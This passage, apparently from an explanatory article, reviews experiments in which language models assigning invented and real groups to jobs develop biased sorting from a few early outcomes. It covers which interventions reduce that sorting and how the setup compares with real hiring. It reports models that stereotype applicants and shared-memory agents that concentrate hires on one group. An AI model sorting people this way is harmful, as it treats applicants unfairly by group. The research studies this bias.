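| Real racial groups | Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct prompt | 1.41 | 0.22 |

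Most models' assignments varied about as much as people's when the groups were invented. GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.56 and 0.60 for variation with the invented villages. Assignments varied much less for real groups, which suggests that the models were following associations they already had.

Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, with a variation of 0.30 for direct prompts, which is closer to the figures for real racial groups. Its variation rose to 0.61 when the prompt asked for reasoning first. The model may associate the names with different kinds of workers. The published prompt also lists four villages and four lines of jobs, so if the order stayed the same in every run, the model could have paired them by position.

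A separate check supports the view that Claude had some initial preference. Wu and colleagues gave models single vacancies with no earlier results and pooled 400 choices for each model and prompt. Claude's index with direct prompts was 0.234, the highest of any model. With 400 choices divided evenly between the villages, chance would produce an index of about 0.02. Wu and colleagues considered Claude's result reassuring because it was below the 0.25 for random assignment, but that baseline comes from games with only 40 choices.

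The variation between runs for o3 is also lower than it seems, because a model that sorts villages almost completely has more room to vary than people do. If o3 had matched villages to job classes at random in each run, its variation should have been about 0.6, so it probably repeated some assignments too. Most of the evidence still suggests that the models formed their biases during the game, but the names or their order may have contributed in some models.

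### What reduced the sorting

Bai and colleagues had already shown, with another 807 people, that encouraging or forcing exploration reduces the sorting. Participants spread their hires more evenly when they earned a bonus for variety, when success was less likely, or when two of the villages were unavailable most of the time. Their ratings of the villages also became more similar, though this effect was weaker.

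Wu and colleagues tried the first two changes on models. The bonus worked best. For each hire, it paid:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from that group in that class of jobs)

A sixth Tufa hired for cleaning work would earn a bonus of 1/6, while a first Weki would earn a full point, as much as a successful hire. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted the villages less than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. But the bonus rewards a low index, so this result shows only that models respond to incentives, and they may still be generalising from a few hires. The bonus also lowered the success rate in a version of the game where the groups really did suit different jobs.

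Cutting the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1 also brought job assignments closer to random, as expected from the estimates above. Most first hires then fail, which lowers the estimate for their village and makes the other villages look better. The effect varied between models. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o came close to random assignment in this version, but its index with direct prompts rose again to 0.82 when the researchers used more realistic success rates for each job.

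Other changes had smaller effects. Asking models to reason first usually lowered the index, but often not significantly, and raising the temperature to 1.5 made a significant difference in only one of four models. Telling models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, helped only sometimes.

In a version where models assigned refugees to Canadian cities, they sorted people less by group when also given each person's age and education. The index fell by an average of 0.70 for ethnic groups, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. The models may have started sorting people by age and education instead, which this index would not detect.

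Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could find real differences between villages. Each village had a success rate of 0.9 in its best class of jobs and 0.75 in its worst. After 40 rounds, the models named the best village for a job only 26.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Wu and colleagues blame a lack of exploration, but the task was very hard, because even a player who explored all 16 combinations of village and job class equally would see only two or three hires for each.

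### What training may still contribute

These results limit the scope of the inheritance hypothesis. Regularities in human-written text cannot explain why a model assigns Aimas to cleaning jobs in one run and to medical jobs in the next. The random outcomes of the first few hires are a better explanation. The results do not count against the hypothesis for real groups, which the models assigned to jobs much more consistently.

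Models may still rely on categories learned in training when they generalise, for example by treating a veterinarian as similar to a doctor. But the prompt also lists the jobs of each class together, so models could sort by class without knowing anything about warmth or competence. In another version of the game, models assigned conscripts to numbered military camps grouped into four branches, and the average index was still 1.26. A name such as "Camp 417" carries no obvious stereotype, so any visible set of categories may be enough for models to generalise.

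The tendency to explore too little may also come from training, and it is not limited to social groups. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models repeatedly chose which of two other AI agents should do a task. They usually settled on one within the first few of 50 rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Models could have learned this habit from text or from post-training that rewards quick, correct answers. Testing base models and their post-trained versions in the same game could help separate these two causes, if the base models can play it.

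### How closely the game resembles hiring

Employers rarely learn right away whether they made a good hire, and they know much more about applicants than where their ancestors lived. The refugee results suggest that relevant details would weaken this kind of bias. A model that screens each résumé in a separate conversation, with no record of earlier hires, could not develop this bias. The risk is greater for a system that keeps a record of its decisions and receives feedback on them.

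Sharing those memories could make the problem worse. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, had ten GPT-4o agents hire from ten equally productive groups over 200 rounds. Every group received between 5% and 15% of the hires when each agent saw only its own results, but a single group received about 80% when all the agents shared their results. The separate agents may have spread their hires much more evenly than the models in Toma City because they received summaries of past results instead of having to work them out, and because there was only one kind of job.

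Real employers, like the players, never see how well rejected applicants would have done. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this problem in *Hiring as Exploration*, using recruitment data from a Fortune 500 company. Conventional algorithms that learned from past outcomes chose candidates who were more likely to be hired after an interview, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the company did. An algorithm that also gave extra weight to candidates whose potential was uncertain improved hiring rates while selecting a more diverse group. These algorithms were not language models, but the results show that exploring more need not lower the quality of the people an employer selects.
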